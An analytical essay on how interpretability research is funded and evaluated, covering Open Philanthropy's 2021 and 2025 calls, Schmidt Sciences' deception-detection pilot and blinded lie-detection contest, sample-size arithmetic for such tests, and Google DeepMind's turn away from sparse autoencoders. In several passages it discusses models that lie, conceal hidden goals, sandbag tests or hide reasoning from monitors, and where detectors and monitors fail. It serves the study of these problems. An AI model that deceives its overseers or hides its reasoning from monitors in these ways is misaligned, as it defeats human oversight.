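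In the call, Open Philanthropy ruled out renewals but said it might invite outstanding grantees to apply for larger grants. Bau received two more grants from Open Philanthropy, each over two years: $562,128, apparently in November 2022, and $1,095,017 in 2024. Grantees had to submit a short progress report every six months, so Open Philanthropy would have had at most one from Bau before it made the November grant, and it can't have based that decision on a long record of results under the first grant.

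Open Philanthropy also made interpretability grants outside the call. It recommended $1 million to Harvard University for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models have developed internal models of their users and themselves. Olah had listed almost the same question in 2021, when he asked how far GPT-3 represents the beliefs and emotions of the people in a conversation.

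### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much larger, offering roughly $40 million over five months and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Individual grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants could start with 300 words. Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 research areas and marked three with a dagger to indicate a high bar. Seven areas came under the heading "model transparency". The last column of the table draws on the longer guide to the call, which explained what Open Philanthropy wanted from proposals in each area.

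| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | * | A comparison with the strongest white-box and black-box baselines |
| Activation monitoring | | A comparison with a strong baseline, such as a model trained or prompted to classify the same behaviour |
| Finding feature representations | | A clear statement of which weakness of SAEs or similar methods the project tackles |
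| Toy models | | A well-defined puzzle about language models, or a small network worth reverse-engineering |
| Externalizing reasoning | | A model that is weak without written reasoning and much stronger with it |
| Interpretability benchmarks | | Tasks that good interpretability methods should be able to solve |
| More transparent architectures | † | A working language model, if only a small one, and a check that it is easier to interpret |

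Another starred area used white-box methods to estimate rare misbehaviour, but it came under a different heading. Excluding that area, interpretability accounted for a third of the areas and one of the eight starred ones.

Open Philanthropy starred applied work in 2025 because, it said, real-world applications had been limited and interpretability had seldom beaten black-box methods. In 2021, Olah had preferred rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model to looser understanding of the whole, because he wanted a path to the full mechanism. Open Philanthropy was now willing to fund what it called "useful kludges". It thought partial understanding could reduce risk, and that trying to use white-box methods was a good way to improve them.

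The dagger also reversed the 2021 call's position on models designed for easier interpretation. Olah had been open to such models, and had said that fully understanding one would count as a milestone if it performed as well as ordinary models and was as easy to train. By 2025 Open Philanthropy thought the subject had historically been more intellectually appealing than tractable, and said it might not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones.

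This reason for a high bar reflects the funder's own limits, so a good proposal on transparent architectures might fail because nobody at Open Philanthropy could recognise its quality. In the call, Open Philanthropy also warned that its whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to show the objectively most important ones. When Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide on an AI alignment forum, it invited readers to comment on its priorities. The stars are therefore better evidence of what these evaluators wanted and felt able to judge than of where another dollar would do the most good.

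### How the baseline rule works

Suppose a team wants to stop the medical chatbot from abandoning its advice when a patient objects. Under the 2025 criteria for applied white-box work, the team should fix the objective, specify what data and model access each method may use, and compare steering with the best prompt it can write and, where appropriate, with fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). Showing that steering helps is not enough. Without such limits, steering could look better only because the team spent three months on the steering vector and ten minutes on the prompt.

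Open Philanthropy said that a mixture of white-box and black-box methods might beat either alone, and that a probe that performed worse than its baseline could still be useful if it improved the combination. In a hypothetical example, a model that reads transcripts catches 80 of 100 deceptive answers and a probe catches 50. Together they catch 90 if 10 of the probe's 50 are among the 20 that the model missed, but only 80 if the model also caught all 50. The probe's marginal value therefore depends on which answers each method misses and how many false alarms the probe adds, so ranking the methods by their separate scores would not show it.

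Open Philanthropy made comparison with strong baselines a condition of eligibility in only two of the seven transparency areas, applied white-box work and activation monitoring. Applicants studying toy models had to meet other conditions. Even in those two areas, Open Philanthropy didn't require white-box methods to beat the baselines by any particular margin, or say what would happen to later funding if they kept performing worse.

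### The evidence in early 2025

The guide cited an experiment in which Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered a model with SAE features to reduce social bias. Open Philanthropy reported that this steering did not outperform prompting, but still asked for research on cases where prompts might fail. One possible case was a model that keeps concealing something when asked about it directly. Steering experiments by Adam Karvonen and colleagues had suggested another, a task that needs very long, detailed instructions.

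A broader comparison came out in January 2025, shortly before the call. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues took 500 concepts from lists of SAE features and tried to make two of Google's open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, bring each concept into their answers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three:

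score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A model that fills a cake recipe with remarks about bridges can't score well just because the concept was "bridges".

On *AxBench*'s steering test, prompting averaged about 0.9 out of 2, simple steering vectors built from average differences in activations scored about 0.24, and SAE features scored less than 0.2. *AxBench* also tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text, and there the same averaging method had an AUROC of about 0.94, against about 0.70 for SAE features. SAEs therefore did badly at both tasks, while a much simpler white-box method did well at detection. A funder who read only the steering scores might have cut support for probes, a decision the results didn't justify.

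The guide's other example concerned behaviour too rare to find by ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small language models, using outputs with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had found the true probabilities by running billions of random inputs. Each method got only about 65,000 runs, and a random sample of that size would usually contain no examples.

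Importance sampling, one family of methods, samples inputs that make the rare output more common, then corrects for the altered sampling. If P(x) is an input's normal probability and Q(x) is its probability in the altered sample, each example of the output counts as P(x)/Q(x). If 2% of the altered inputs produce the output, and each is 1,000 times more likely in the altered sample than in normal use, the estimate is 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. Activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any examples of the rare output, runs ordinary inputs through the model, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output.

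Importance sampling performed better than the other approach, and both beat random sampling. The guide describes importance sampling as a black-box technique, but Wu and Hilton's versions used gradients to find suitable inputs. Computing gradients requires the weights, so on a strict definition both methods were white-box.

Open Philanthropy wanted work on both methods but said it was more excited about activation extrapolation, even though importance sampling had performed better. Importance sampling has to find examples of a behaviour, and some behaviours may be too rare, or have preconditions too complex, for any search to find one. In this starred area, Open Philanthropy therefore gave more weight to a method's potential usefulness than to its current test results.

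### Beyond SAEs, and towards benchmarks

Open Philanthropy called SAEs a significant breakthrough but also listed reasons not to rely on them. SAEs made errors when reconstructing a model's activations. These errors seemed to matter, and better SAEs didn't seem to be eliminating them. Many features represented concepts that were less clear-cut than their names suggested, or combined several simpler ones. Open Philanthropy published this before Google DeepMind reported weak results with SAEs.

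Open Philanthropy wanted projects that questioned the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs work best if a model stores each concept as a direction in its activations, with more of the concept meaning a greater distance along that direction. But a model might store the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a method that looks for lines could split that circle into separate features. SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at once, so they could miss features that are nearly always active or split a general idea into dozens of very specific ones.

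Researchers can also misread results from their own new methods. A sufficiently powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the model never represented. To check for this, the guide suggests training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, or on activations from a randomised model. If the probe does nearly as well there, its success is weak evidence about the original network.

Researchers can test an interpretability method by building a network that runs a known algorithm and checking whether the method recovers it. Open Philanthropy noted that an existing set of these networks put each step of the algorithm in a separate component, so they couldn't test whether a method can separate two computations inside the same component. Interpreting real networks probably requires this ability. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for test networks structured more like ordinary ones.

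Open Philanthropy wanted common benchmarks but also warned against small changes to SAEs that merely raised a score on established metrics. These aims are in some tension, because once a field has a benchmark, people will work on the score. Open Philanthropy handled this in the call by preferring methods that differed substantially from existing ones, which leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

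### When the baseline rule picks the wrong method

Comparing methods on today's models favours those that work when models mostly cooperate. Prompting is a strong baseline because models usually do what the prompt asks, and reading a model's output works when the output is roughly honest. Safety researchers want white-box methods largely for cases where neither is true. A funder that requires every method to show its value on today's models may reject one it will need in those cases.

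With invented numbers, suppose a black-box test catches 90 of 100 hidden faults in today's models and a white-box test catches 70. In models that deliberately conceal things, the black-box test catches 10 and the white-box test 60. Let q be the probability that the models that matter turn out to be of the concealing kind. The white-box test is the better investment if

70(1 − q) + 60q > 90(1 − q) + 10q,

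which is true whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29%. A baseline test on today's models would favour the black-box method even if q were 80%.

The figure of 60 is the weak point in this argument, because white-box methods may not hold up against concealment. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to conceal something. If the white-box figure were also 10, no value of q would favour white-box methods. Dropping baselines would therefore be a mistake, and it would be better to run the comparison on models built to deceive. The 2025 call left room for this. It expressed interest in cases where prompting fails, and it had a separate starred area for models with deliberately implanted misbehaviour.

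Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for its 2025 call for AI safety research. The first was safety for AI agents of roughly human ability, and the second was to find techniques that would remain reliable as AI went far beyond human level. It expected many current techniques to fail at that point because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers completely. It called for fundamental research that would let people predict how a model will act in new settings, perhaps by making its internal structure easier to understand. In a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the original version of the page, it conceded that early research of this kind often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be enough time.

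The baseline condition did not apply to toy models or new ways of finding features, and estimating rare misbehaviour, which is long-horizon research, got a star. Open Philanthropy also invited applied researchers to investigate why white-box methods fail, so a negative result could be a good outcome. But none of the more fundamental areas under model transparency got a star, and the area most explicitly about superintelligence, new "moonshots" for aligning it, got a dagger. Open Philanthropy took the long-term problem seriously when it drew up its list of areas, but applicants seeking funding would have had good reason to pick something testable.

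### Which grants followed

Open Philanthropy listed the recipients of the 2021 call by research direction. There seems to be no such list for 2025, so anyone tracing the $40 million has to work from individual grants, but the call isn't named in the public interpretability grants.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2025) is the best match by date. It records a grant of $499,597 over three years, awarded that June. Emma Pierson had used SAEs to find features of texts that predict an outcome, such as the words in a restaurant review that go with a high rating, and then had a language model turn them into hypotheses that people can test. She would use the grant to look for features of prompts that cause AI models to give harmful answers, which fits the call's interest in finding dangerous inputs. But the SAE here is a tool for analysing prompts, and the project as described doesn't require looking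 inside the model that gives the harmful answer, so the grant might not count as interpretability even though it mentions SAEs.

Good Ventures also lists a $743,500 gift to Stanford University for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench*. The notice is undated, so it doesn't show whether the gift came before or after those results.

Research papers show that support for less applied work continued. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a grant from Coefficient Giving, and its subject is close to what Olah asked for in 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) acknowledges Coefficient Giving's support for four of its authors. One has the initials YB and may be Yonatan Belinkov, who was on the 2022 list.

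The University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (April 2026) reported a $270,000 grant from Coefficient Giving. Even if this grant, the Berkeley grant and the Stanford gift all came from the 2025 call, they would make up less than 4% of the $40 million. That percentage is weak evidence of interpretability's actual share, since other awards may be missing.

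If its experiments work, Wiegreffe's project will give funders some evidence about how long a judge that reads a model's reasoning will remain a strong baseline. Her team will measure how much written reasoning a model needs for problems of increasing difficulty, then limit how much of it a supervisor can see to find the point where monitoring fails. They will also study whether models can hide intermediate steps in their style or choice of words. One possible remedy is to disable some of a model's internal pathways so that it has to write out its reasoning.

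## How to tie further funding to a test set in advance

Open Philanthropy didn't say how the results of its baseline comparisons would affect later funding. A funder can settle this with staged funding, paying for a small first stage and announcing in advance what a larger payment will depend on. Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, partly did this in its 2026 pilot programme in interpretability.

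### The 2026 pilot

Schmidt Sciences offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. It wanted tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it, and the tools had to outperform baselines with no access to the weights. If the pilot uncovered "signs of meaningful progress", a "significantly larger investment" might follow.

Schmidt Sciences set a narrow scope that excluded general-purpose auditing and work on sparse autoencoders that didn't test whether they help with monitoring or steering. Applicants therefore couldn't request money to understand models better in the hope of finding a use later.

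Schmidt Sciences also invited negative results on steering, especially ones showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better. A researcher whose next grant depends on success has a reason to keep trying tests until one gives a good result. The invitation weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since the larger investment still depends on progress.

Some government research programmes set numerical targets, but Schmidt Sciences gave no threshold for "meaningful progress". It didn't say how many projects would have to beat their baselines, by how much, on what test or by when. Grantees will write interim and final reports and meet programme officers, but Schmidt Sciences says those meetings are not evaluative. Leaving the threshold open has some merit, because grantees can't tailor their work to a target, and a funder may not know in advance what progress will look like. But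 it means outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later funding decision followed the evidence.

Schmidt Sciences was stricter with applicants to a sister programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, whose grants can reach $5 million or more. It warned that proposals often fail because they don't say what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. In the programme's research agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would justify relying on a deception detector in a deployment decision, and what would falsify the claim that the detector is reliable enough. A good answer would also serve as a condition for the pilot's larger investment.

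Applications for the pilot closed on 26 May 2026, with decisions due that summer. In late November, the news list on Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* page included $10 million for research on AI and the humanities and a new group of 28 AI fellows, but no interpretability awards and no larger investment. Even if the awards went out on time, the one-year projects won't finish until mid-2027 and the three-year projects until mid-2029.

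### The blinded contest

Schmidt Sciences also planned a contest in which red teams would produce examples of deception and blue teams would try to detect them without knowing what the red teams had done. According to its *AI Interpretability* page, this would force blue teams to show that their tools reveal deceptive behaviour that nobody had told them about. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that contests of this kind were among the top choices when one workshop group voted on about 30 ideas it had collected for testing lie detectors.

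Making a blue team submit its detector before it sees the test, a form of blinding, rules out several ways the team could fool itself. Without blinding, a researcher who knows that a model is hiding a fact about the user can search thousands of features until one seems to match, adjust a probe until it catches the known lies, or report only the examples on which the probe works.

The contest took place in the summer of 2026 as *Aletheia's Quest*. Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs said in their *Red Team* call that they wanted to learn how much white-box access adds beyond black-box tools. (NDIF is a Northeastern University service that gives researchers remote access to models' internals, and Cadenza Labs is a lie-detection research group.) Each red team would get $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing, then another $15,000 if its dataset met a specification it had agreed with the organisers.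 Like the pilot's, this funding was staged, but its condition was much clearer.

According to the *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) page from Cadenza Labs, NDIF and Schmidt Sciences, nine teams produced the datasets. The organisers ran the blue teams' code on hidden data and ranked it by AUROC. EleutherAI reports that 11 of the 30 teams that signed up submitted nothing.

The contest tested a narrower skill than Schmidt Sciences first described. Each answer was either honest or a lie, so blue teams knew what they were looking for. In a blind game that Anthropic ran, by contrast, teams had to investigate a model with a hidden objective.

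*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detectors with the published white-box entries on eight of the ten hidden datasets. The top entry averaged 0.868. The best score on each dataset ranged from 0.992 down to 0.610, with the lowest on transcripts of the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower.

Al Zami and colleagues' main detector shows why hidden test data matter. It combines two directions in a model's activations, one found by having the model role-play deceptive and honest characters and the other by comparing questions it can answer with questions nobody can. The detector averaged 0.906 on five existing datasets of lies by a Llama model. The team then fixed their procedure before reading any of the contest's test data, and the average fell to 0.657, which would have ranked 16th of 30. A standard probe scored 0.784, which would have ranked fifth.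 The contest used different models, so hiding the test data doesn't explain the whole drop.

The winning white-box entry scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. EleutherAI's entry also included self-grading, but it read the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", which the rules counted as internal information. This kind of method is close to asking the model a question, but a funder could easily take a win for it as a win for interpretability.

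Schmidt Sciences also can't use the contest to judge whether its pilot worked. The contest ended in July 2026, before any grantee could have produced results, so it measured methods that already existed. A second contest with new hidden data could test what the grantees build.

### How many models a pilot needs

Suppose the first stage of a programme ends with a contest in which red teams plant a problem in each of 40 models. White-box teams find the problem in 14 of their 20 models (70%), and black-box teams find it in 10 of the other 20 (50%). The funder then has to decide whether a gap of 20 percentage points is enough to release more money.

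That depends on how much the gap could vary by luck. If a method finds a fraction p of the problems, the variance of its observed success rate over n models is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent rates add up, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20) = √0.023 ≈ 0.152.

The gap of 0.20, or 20 points, is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 19% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that figure is 5% or less, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to +50 points, so white-box methods could be slightly worse or much better.

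To find the right size for the test, suppose that the true rates really are 70% and 50%. If there were no real difference and both methods found 60%, the standard error with n models per group would be √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/n), or 0.693/√n. A significant gap has to exceed 1.96 times that. With the true rates, the observed gap will scatter around 0.20 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)/√n, or 0.678/√n. For 80% of the possible results to be significant, the cutoff has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors below 0.20. This gives

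0.20 = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)/√n ≈ 1.928/√n,

so √n is about 9.64 and n is about 93. The funder needs 93 models per group, or 186 altogether. With only 20 per group, the chance of detecting the same true gap is about 25%, so three out of four such pilots would miss a large, real advantage. And if the true rates were 60% and 50%, the test would need about 390 models per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

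A red team in the Schmidt Sciences contest could receive up to $27,000. If each model with a planted problem cost that much, 186 models would cost about $5 million, five times the largest pilot grant. One team could presumably train several models for $27,000, but models made by the same recipe tend to have the same weaknesses, so a funder learns less from ten of them than from ten made independently. Similarly, the contest's ten hidden datasets contained more than 2,200 transcripts, but for judging whether a detector will work on a new kind of lie, the sample size is closer to ten.

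It is cheaper to give both groups the same models. Then only the models on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose white-box teams alone would find the problem in 25% of the models and black-box teams alone in 5%. The gap is still 20 points, the groups disagree on 30% of the models, and the number needed is

(1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √(0.30 − 0.20²))² / 0.20² ≈ 57.

That is 57 models in total instead of 186, for about $1.5 million. If the groups disagreed more often, the saving would be smaller.

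Some real blinded games have been much smaller. Jordan and Joseph describe one with five models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The blue team classified one of the five correctly with black-box methods and probes, and two when it could also fine-tune the models. A game this small can show that detection is hard, but one extra correct classification is very little evidence about whether the additional access helped.

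A funder could set a looser condition than statistical significance, such as promising more money if white-box teams find the problem in at least four more models out of 20 than teams using the other method. If both methods find half of the problems on average, white-box teams will meet this condition by luck about 13% of the time. If the true rates are 70% for white-box teams and 50% for the others, white-box teams will meet it a little over half the time. That may be good enough for a second grant of $2 million, but before a grant of $100 million, it would be worth spending a few million on a better test.

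### Five choices to make before the test

A test that makes the wrong comparison can't be fixed with a large sample. Schmidt Sciences made the main choices quite differently in the pilot and the contest.

| Choice | Pilot | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Many kinds of deception, including omission and manipulation | Statements the model believes to be false |
| Baseline | Methods without access to weights | A separate black-box track |
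| Budget parity | Not specified | Same judge model and time limit in both tracks |
| Threshold | "Signs of meaningful progress" | Rank by AUROC, for prizes only |
| Who judges | Staff and outside reviewers for proposals, nobody named for progress | Organisers, by running code on hidden data |

**Target behaviour.** The contest's definition is easier to score, but EleutherAI warns that an AI agent on a long task may deceive people by leaving things out, without making any clearly false claim. Planted lies can also be unlike natural ones. For example, one model in the contest's development data insisted that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta. Cooney and colleagues also have doubts about what such models believe, so some planted lies may not be lies at all.

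Al Zami and colleagues suggest checking a detector by running the same transcripts through the original model, before it was trained to lie. If the detector can already separate the lies from the honest answers there, it is reacting to the text, and its success is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Black-box judges can also benefit from a shortcut. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which a model gave the same "I don't know" reply, truthfully in half of them. Judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the model knew. This might stop working when the model knows much more than the judge.

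**Baseline.** On the contest's validation data, the organisers' simple black-box judge had an average AUROC of 0.758, and EleutherAI's white-box method had 0.945, a lead of 0.187. EleutherAI also improved the black-box method, using the same small judge model, and got 0.926, which reduced the white-box lead to 0.019. Even asking the model directly can be a strong baseline. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had responded truthfully, and the median AUROC was 0.91, the same as for a probe.

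**Equal budgets.** Both tracks of the contest had the same judge model and a limit of 30 minutes per dataset. In the first week, a black-box team led with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 to EleutherAI's 0.71, but the organisers disqualified its entry because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A funder who leaves the budget open may compare judges instead of methods. In the pilot, each grantee could choose how much to spend on its own baseline and had little reason to spend much.

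The funder has to choose both a metric and a threshold. EleutherAI's white-box lead was 0.019 in AUROC but 0.058 in balanced accuracy, so a funder that required a lead of 0.05 would pay under one metric and refuse under the other. The contest's leaderboard switched from balanced accuracy to AUROC after three weeks. That did little harm in a contest for prizes, but a funder that could choose the metric after seeing the scores could justify either decision.

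AUROC is also a poor condition by itself. In *AgentDecept*, a probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of lies, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. A better condition would set a false-alarm rate and the share of lies a tool must catch at that rate. In *Telling FIBS*, both the probe and the models' own answers caught only about 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate.

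Optimising for the test is a separate danger. During the contest, teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and see its validation score. Even without such feedback, picking the best of many entries makes a field look better than it is. If ten independent white-box teams each had a 50% chance of finding the problem in each of 20 models, the best team would find 13 or 14 on average. The funder in the earlier example might compare this score with a single black-box team's 10 and conclude that white-box access helps. To avoid this, the funder should pick the best method on one set of models and then test it on a new set.

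In the contest, hidden labels and a fixed metric left the organisers little room for opinion. In the pilot, programme officers may have to decide whether their own programme has made enough progress to expand, so an outside judge would be more credible. The judge would also need to check that the test was set up correctly. In the contest, red teams trained some ordinary models to lie by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it is unclear whether the official white-box readings of some models were taken with these adapters switched on. If they were off, white-box teams were looking for signs of lying in the activations of models that had not been trained to lie.

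### Conditions on hiring and conditions on results

A funder can also make later payments depend on inputs, as Coefficient Giving did with part of its grant to Resolution. These conditions are easy to check, and the recipient has a fair amount of control over meeting them, but it can meet them all even if none of its methods work.

Making funding conditional on results deals with that problem but creates others. A good team can fail a small test through bad luck, as the 20-model example shows. Researchers will also prefer projects that can produce a score before the deadline. And a new organisation may struggle to recruit if next year's salaries depend on an experiment that hasn't been run. It therefore makes sense to give a new laboratory with a broad agenda money for salaries as it hires. Money to scale up a particular detector should depend on how well the detector works.

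Schmidt Sciences avoided some of these problems by attaching its condition to the pilot as a whole, so a grantee who reports that fine-tuning beat her steering method doesn't automatically lose her own grant. Schmidt Sciences also still has time to make the condition precise. If the awards went out on schedule, the first final reports won't arrive until mid-2027, and until then it can publish a test, a baseline and a required margin without knowing which decision they will lead to.

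## How Google DeepMind redirected its team after weak results

While Schmidt Sciences waits for its pilot's results, Google DeepMind has already changed the work of Neel Nanda's interpretability team after disappointing tests. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it published negative results and gave SAE research lower priority, and that December it set out a new way of choosing projects. No funder is known to have required any of this.

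### The 2024 plan

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) said the team aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic science. That July, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open model Gemma 2.

The team hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into a list of readable concepts, which would make most other interpretability work easier. The team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. Some new designs improved this score, but nobody could say what the improvement would let researchers do. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

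Later work suggests the score was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### The harmful-intent test

The team then looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about, reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to do ambitious things, they should already make something new possible. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

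The team chose to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. An ordinary linear probe can use everything in the activations, including quirks of the training data, while an SAE probe uses only a few features. The researchers expected this restriction to help the SAE probe on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to rely on those quirks.

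The training prompts included four jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contained. For the unfamiliar test, the researchers used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the unfamiliar test.

The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe using about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

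Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE had lost useful information. The probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If those figures are in AUROC, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell to about 0.951, so the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one in 20 pairs instead of one in 1,000.

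However, the task could show SAE probes doing worse than the ordinary probe or matching it, but not beating it by a useful margin. The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so a perfect SAE probe would have led by only 0.001. The team would also have taken it as a good sign if SAEs had come close to the baseline in a different way. On unfamiliar prompts, the best single feature from the retrained SAEs came close in some cases, but the team hadn't set a numerical threshold for "close".

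SAEs had also helped the researchers clean the data for their comparison with an ordinary probe. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before running the comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have relied on them and done worse on new data.

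Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have underperformed. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. Or SAE features may capture the quirks of a dataset just as well as its real subject. The researchers guessed that the cause was a combination of these, which makes it hard to tell how much of the problem future SAEs would share.

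### A broader test of the same idea

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. They asked whether a practitioner who already had five standard kinds of classifier would gain anything from SAE probes as well. She picks whichever method does best on validation data, so her gain is

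A(best of baselines and SAE probes) − A(best of baselines),

where A is the AUROC of the chosen method on separate test data. This comes close to measuring an SAE's marginal value.

Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average result got slightly worse. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain when she had as few as two training examples, or when one of the two classes made up only 5% of the data. Mislabelled training data would have made her validation scores unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear method, and found no overall advantage for the SAE probe.

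On eight datasets with altered test examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Despite its sensible name, the feature had learned an English phrase instead of the idea of a living room.

The study also shows how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. SAE probes that used only the last word-piece of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes use the whole text, on a sample of 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines were still limited to the last word-piece. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

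This study is only partly independent confirmation. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, but Nanda was the senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-led the March report, was a co-author. Smith and colleagues cited two other negative studies alongside it. One, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, had three authors, including another member of Nanda's team. The other, the early 2025 steering comparison *AxBench*, came from a separate group.

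Still, these researchers had little motive to make SAEs look bad. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they really wanted SAEs to win, and the DeepMind team had spent a year working on them. The overlap between the two groups matters more than their motives, because people who work together tend to choose similar tasks and overlook the same things.

### The decision in March 2025

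Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They lowered the priority of SAE research because other studies had also found negative results, the list of known defects in SAEs was growing, and convincing successes were scarce. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a case where SAEs beat a baseline. The team planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models that others had trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length. It said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems with SAEs.

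The team used an explicit measure in this decision but had no rule for how the result should determine the choice. It had a prediction, a baseline and a score, and weighed the result with much other evidence. Team members disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent test deserved.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had tested the wrong claim. He thought even a flawless SAE, with every feature readable and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which may not be true even if SAEs are good. A fairer test would let people read the features and delete those that look irrelevant.

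Marks also said that when a simple method outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole. He counts most linear probes as outside interpretability, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier isn't trying to understand anything. Under the broader definition that includes probes, DeepMind had found that one interpretability method beat another. A funder who accepts that definition might move money from SAEs to probes, while one who agrees with Marks might move it out of interpretability.

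### How the new strategy works

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It planned instead to identify problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. It would then choose those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, such as working with activations or investigating why a model did something strange.

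Each project needs a "North Star", a goal concerning future models, and a proxy task on today's models. A proxy task passes the team's test if success on it would make the team believe it had moved closer to the North Star. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because nobody knows how much a given reduction matters.

If the North Star is to find hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task can be a blind game like Anthropic's, in which teams try to discover a model's secret goal. If they succeed, that is some evidence that the method would work on a model whose goal nobody knows. Another North Star could be to detect deception, and its proxy task could be to catch models that lie about having faked software tests. But the team thinks it may be better to postpone that work until researchers have clearer examples of natural deception. A detector could do very well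 on models that write "I should lie now" and miss every model that lies more carefully.

In one project the team supervised, researchers kept the same proxy task while trying and abandoning several methods. The task was to stop a model from learning to rely on a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. The method that eventually worked was to remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

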